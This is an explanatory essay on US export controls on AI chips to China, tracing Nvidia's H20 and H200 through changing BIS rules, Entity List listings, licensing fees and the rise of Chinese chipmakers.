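On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing therefore does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

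Trade records provide some broader evidence of diversion through the region. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its immediate destination, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap alone does not show that anyone broke the law, because the trade category includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, so many probably contained AI chips. Country groups and headquarters tests are of limited use against this trade because a smuggler can give the exporter an acceptable buyer and destination.

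An Entity List entry does not depend on a chip's performance, so it can cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds. But Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, sees a possible gap. It probably arises because Megaspeed needs a licence for all items under US export controls, but a weaker chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Singapore may not be under them. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers only those that meet the thresholds, unless BIS attaches a broader version to the listing, as it did for Biren and Moore Threads.

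## The H20 and what became of it

The best-known chip below the 3A090 thresholds is Nvidia's H20. Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published the specifications of the H20 and those of two smaller chips for China, the L20 and L2. The firm wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on computing power and performance density.

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, only 32 below the threshold of 2400. The chip uses the same die as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of

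2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

The density limit for a datacentre chip with this TPP is 3.2. On this die, a density of 3.2 would correspond to a TPP of about 2,600, so Nvidia had more room on density than on TPP.

Nvidia made the H20 by disabling part of a large die it was already making. Disabled circuits still count towards the die's area, so this lowers the performance density as well as the TPP. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* describes a chip with 41 percent fewer cores than the H100. That cut alone would have left a TPP above 9,000, so Nvidia must also have slowed the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic fell much less, from 67 trillion operations per second to 44 trillion. This is probably why the H20 scored only 28 percent lower in the synthetic test Wccftech reports, which is a poor guide to how well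 it would train a model.

The L20 and L2 meet other parts of the limits. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 on a 608-square-millimetre die, which puts its density just under the 3.2 limit. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* attributes the L20's reduced performance to the 4800 threshold, but the density limit is much tighter for a datacentre chip on this die. The L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, below the 1600 at which density begins to matter.

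The table below compares the H20 with related chips. It includes the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, which the United States eventually allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The H200's figures come from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
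| H800 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its links run at full speed again because the 2023 rule no longer limited them. Its memory is also larger and faster than the H100's.

### Why a weak chip can generate text quickly

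For every token it generates, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the stored record of the conversation. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. If one chip runs this model for one user, the H20 can read the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds and so produce at most 57 tokens per second. The H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds and can produce at most 48. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations per token, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster for this user, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its computing power.

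The H20's advantage disappears when the chip serves many users at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. This simple model leaves out the reading of each user's conversation record, which favours the H20, especially in long conversations.

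The chip also has to process the user's prompt before the model can answer. This step, called prefill, handles many tokens at once, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take at least 4.7 seconds on the H20 and about 0.7 seconds on the H100. Training also depends mostly on arithmetic speed. A company would need about 13,700 H20s to match the computing power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

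BIS set no limit on memory bandwidth in 3A090, which left a gap in the 2023 test. It knew that fast memory was typical of AI chips, since it told foundries to treat high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) modelled many possible chips to find how fast a design that complied with the limits could run language models. The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding, the stage in which a chip generates the answer. One would expect this pattern from rules that limit arithmetic but not memory. However, the study considered limits on link bandwidth as well as on TPP and density, so its percentages do not measure the effect of the 2023 thresholds alone.

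Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding features of a chip's architecture to the limits. Together with existing measures, these features predicted performance much better than theoretical computing power did, with a spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower. They also argue that regulators could specify gaming chips whose architecture makes them poor at AI. BIS would then have less need to ask whether a company "designed or marketed" a product for datacentres.

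### A workaround or a permitted chip?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo seemed to regard such chips as workarounds. In December 2023 she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold and it enabled China to do AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. The H20 fits that description, because Nvidia set its TPP 1.3 percent below the limit and kept the features that make it useful for language models.

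But companies can also use a threshold to work out what they may sell. BIS chose limits that left room for a datacentre chip with a TPP just under 2400. It had spent a year watching Nvidia design products around the previous limits, so someone at the agency probably expected another one. BIS also tightened its chip controls in December 2024, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes, but did not stop sales of the H20. The chip was still on sale when Raimondo left office in January 2025.

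Both views are reasonable because the H20's strength depends on how it is used. For training, it is the weaker chip that the rule was meant to permit. For generating text, it can compete with the H100, and this use became more important after 2023. Newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and companies train them partly by generating many attempted answers and rewarding the good ones. Memory bandwidth was therefore more relevant in 2025 than in 2023, even to a rule concerned only with training.

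### The 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia did not publish separate figures for the H20 in 2024. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion in the financial year to January 2025, but that figure also covers gaming cards and other products. In the following quarter, the H20 alone brought in $4.6 billion before the US government intervened.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a securities filing by the company. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The revised 3A090 did not measure either kind of bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It imposed the requirement through a notice to the company and did not change the thresholds in 3A090, so the H20 needed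 a licence although it was still outside that entry.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter. Nvidia had designed the chip for China under the October 2023 rule, so it had few other buyers when the rules changed.

The government reversed course within months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and in August the Trump administration said that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. At the end of August, according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation containing this requirement. Nvidia had earned nothing from H20 sales to China in the latest quarter,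 but it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next one if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

By then Beijing was an obstacle too, and American permission was not enough to restart the trade that the April licence requirement had stopped. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Nvidia blamed the absence of large orders on geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

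### The H200 and the January 2026 policy

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and of AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra recounts. BIS put the policy into effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It reviews an application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip meets both of these limits and the application satisfies further conditions:

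TPP < 21,000, **and**

total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that "total DRAM bandwidth" means the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with its DRAM, the kind of memory that AI chips use. The H200 is about 25 percent below both ceilings. The MI325X, whose dense 8-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 20,900, is much closer to the TPP ceiling of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that number with the MI325X in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 is far above the ceiling, at roughly 36,000.

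The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had now published a limit on the memory bandwidth of AI chips, but used it only to decide how to review licence applications. The H200 is still classified under 3A090.a and still needs a licence. But the change made the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power, eligible for approval nine months after the government had blocked the H20. BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in its press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

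Nvidia has to bring H200s from the factory in Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and BIS still presumes denial for exports from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This arrangement is probably appealing partly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

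Sales began slowly. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His agency may not have been the cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but they also needed Beijing's permission to import them.

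ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received the first H200 deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence allowed it up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious location but did not have enough electricity to run them.

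By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed datacentre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, but server prices in the AsiaOne article imply that an H200 cost over $30,000 even before the recent shortage. Either the stockpile is smaller than the sources believed or most of it did not come from that quarter's licensed sales.

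On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" these licensed products to China and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason. Her statement covered Nvidia's whole Hopper generation of datacentre chips, including the H200 and the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China three years earlier.

### Workstation cards in place of the H20

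Chinese companies have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful card for professional workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceed six million. Nvidia may be able to make only three million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they requested.

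Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the buyers mainly want the cards for inference. Nvidia may be relying on the exemption for chips not designed or marketed for datacentres, though three internet companies ordering three million cards are surely not buying them for office computers. Deliveries should begin in early 2027. A year before these orders, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar cut-down card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped the United States would allow something better.

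### Chinese chipmakers

One company had warned BIS that Chinese and other foreign suppliers would take the sales that American firms lost. BIS promised to keep the controls focused. The controls also guarded against Chinese competition, because they aimed to stop China from making its own advanced chips. On the day BIS released the October 2023 rule, it issued another that tightened limits on chipmaking equipment.

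Much of the warning has come true. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the restrictions had reduced the company's share of the Chinese market for AI datacentre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. In August 2026 James wrote that Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, argues that American policy is "actively counterproductive" to its own goals and could devastate the domestic chip industry. Nvidia, at least, is growing. Its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and it forecast further growth without assuming any sales of datacentre processors to China.

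It is harder to say how much the American controls contributed to the Chinese firms' success. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to license it, then held back the H200. According to AsiaOne's report on the stockpile, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and planned to allow limited numbers of H200s for training. The controls gave Beijing a strong reason to seek independence from American suppliers, but it had pursued that aim since well before 2022.

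Chinese chips have not satisfied demand either. They have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, and by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese manufacturers have gained most where their customers had little choice. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* calls China a "captive domestic market" and gives figures for Russia, where buyers also have trouble getting American chips. Cards based on Nvidia's chips still made up about 84 percent of the AI accelerators sold in Russia, though the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card that does not compete with China's datacentre chips.
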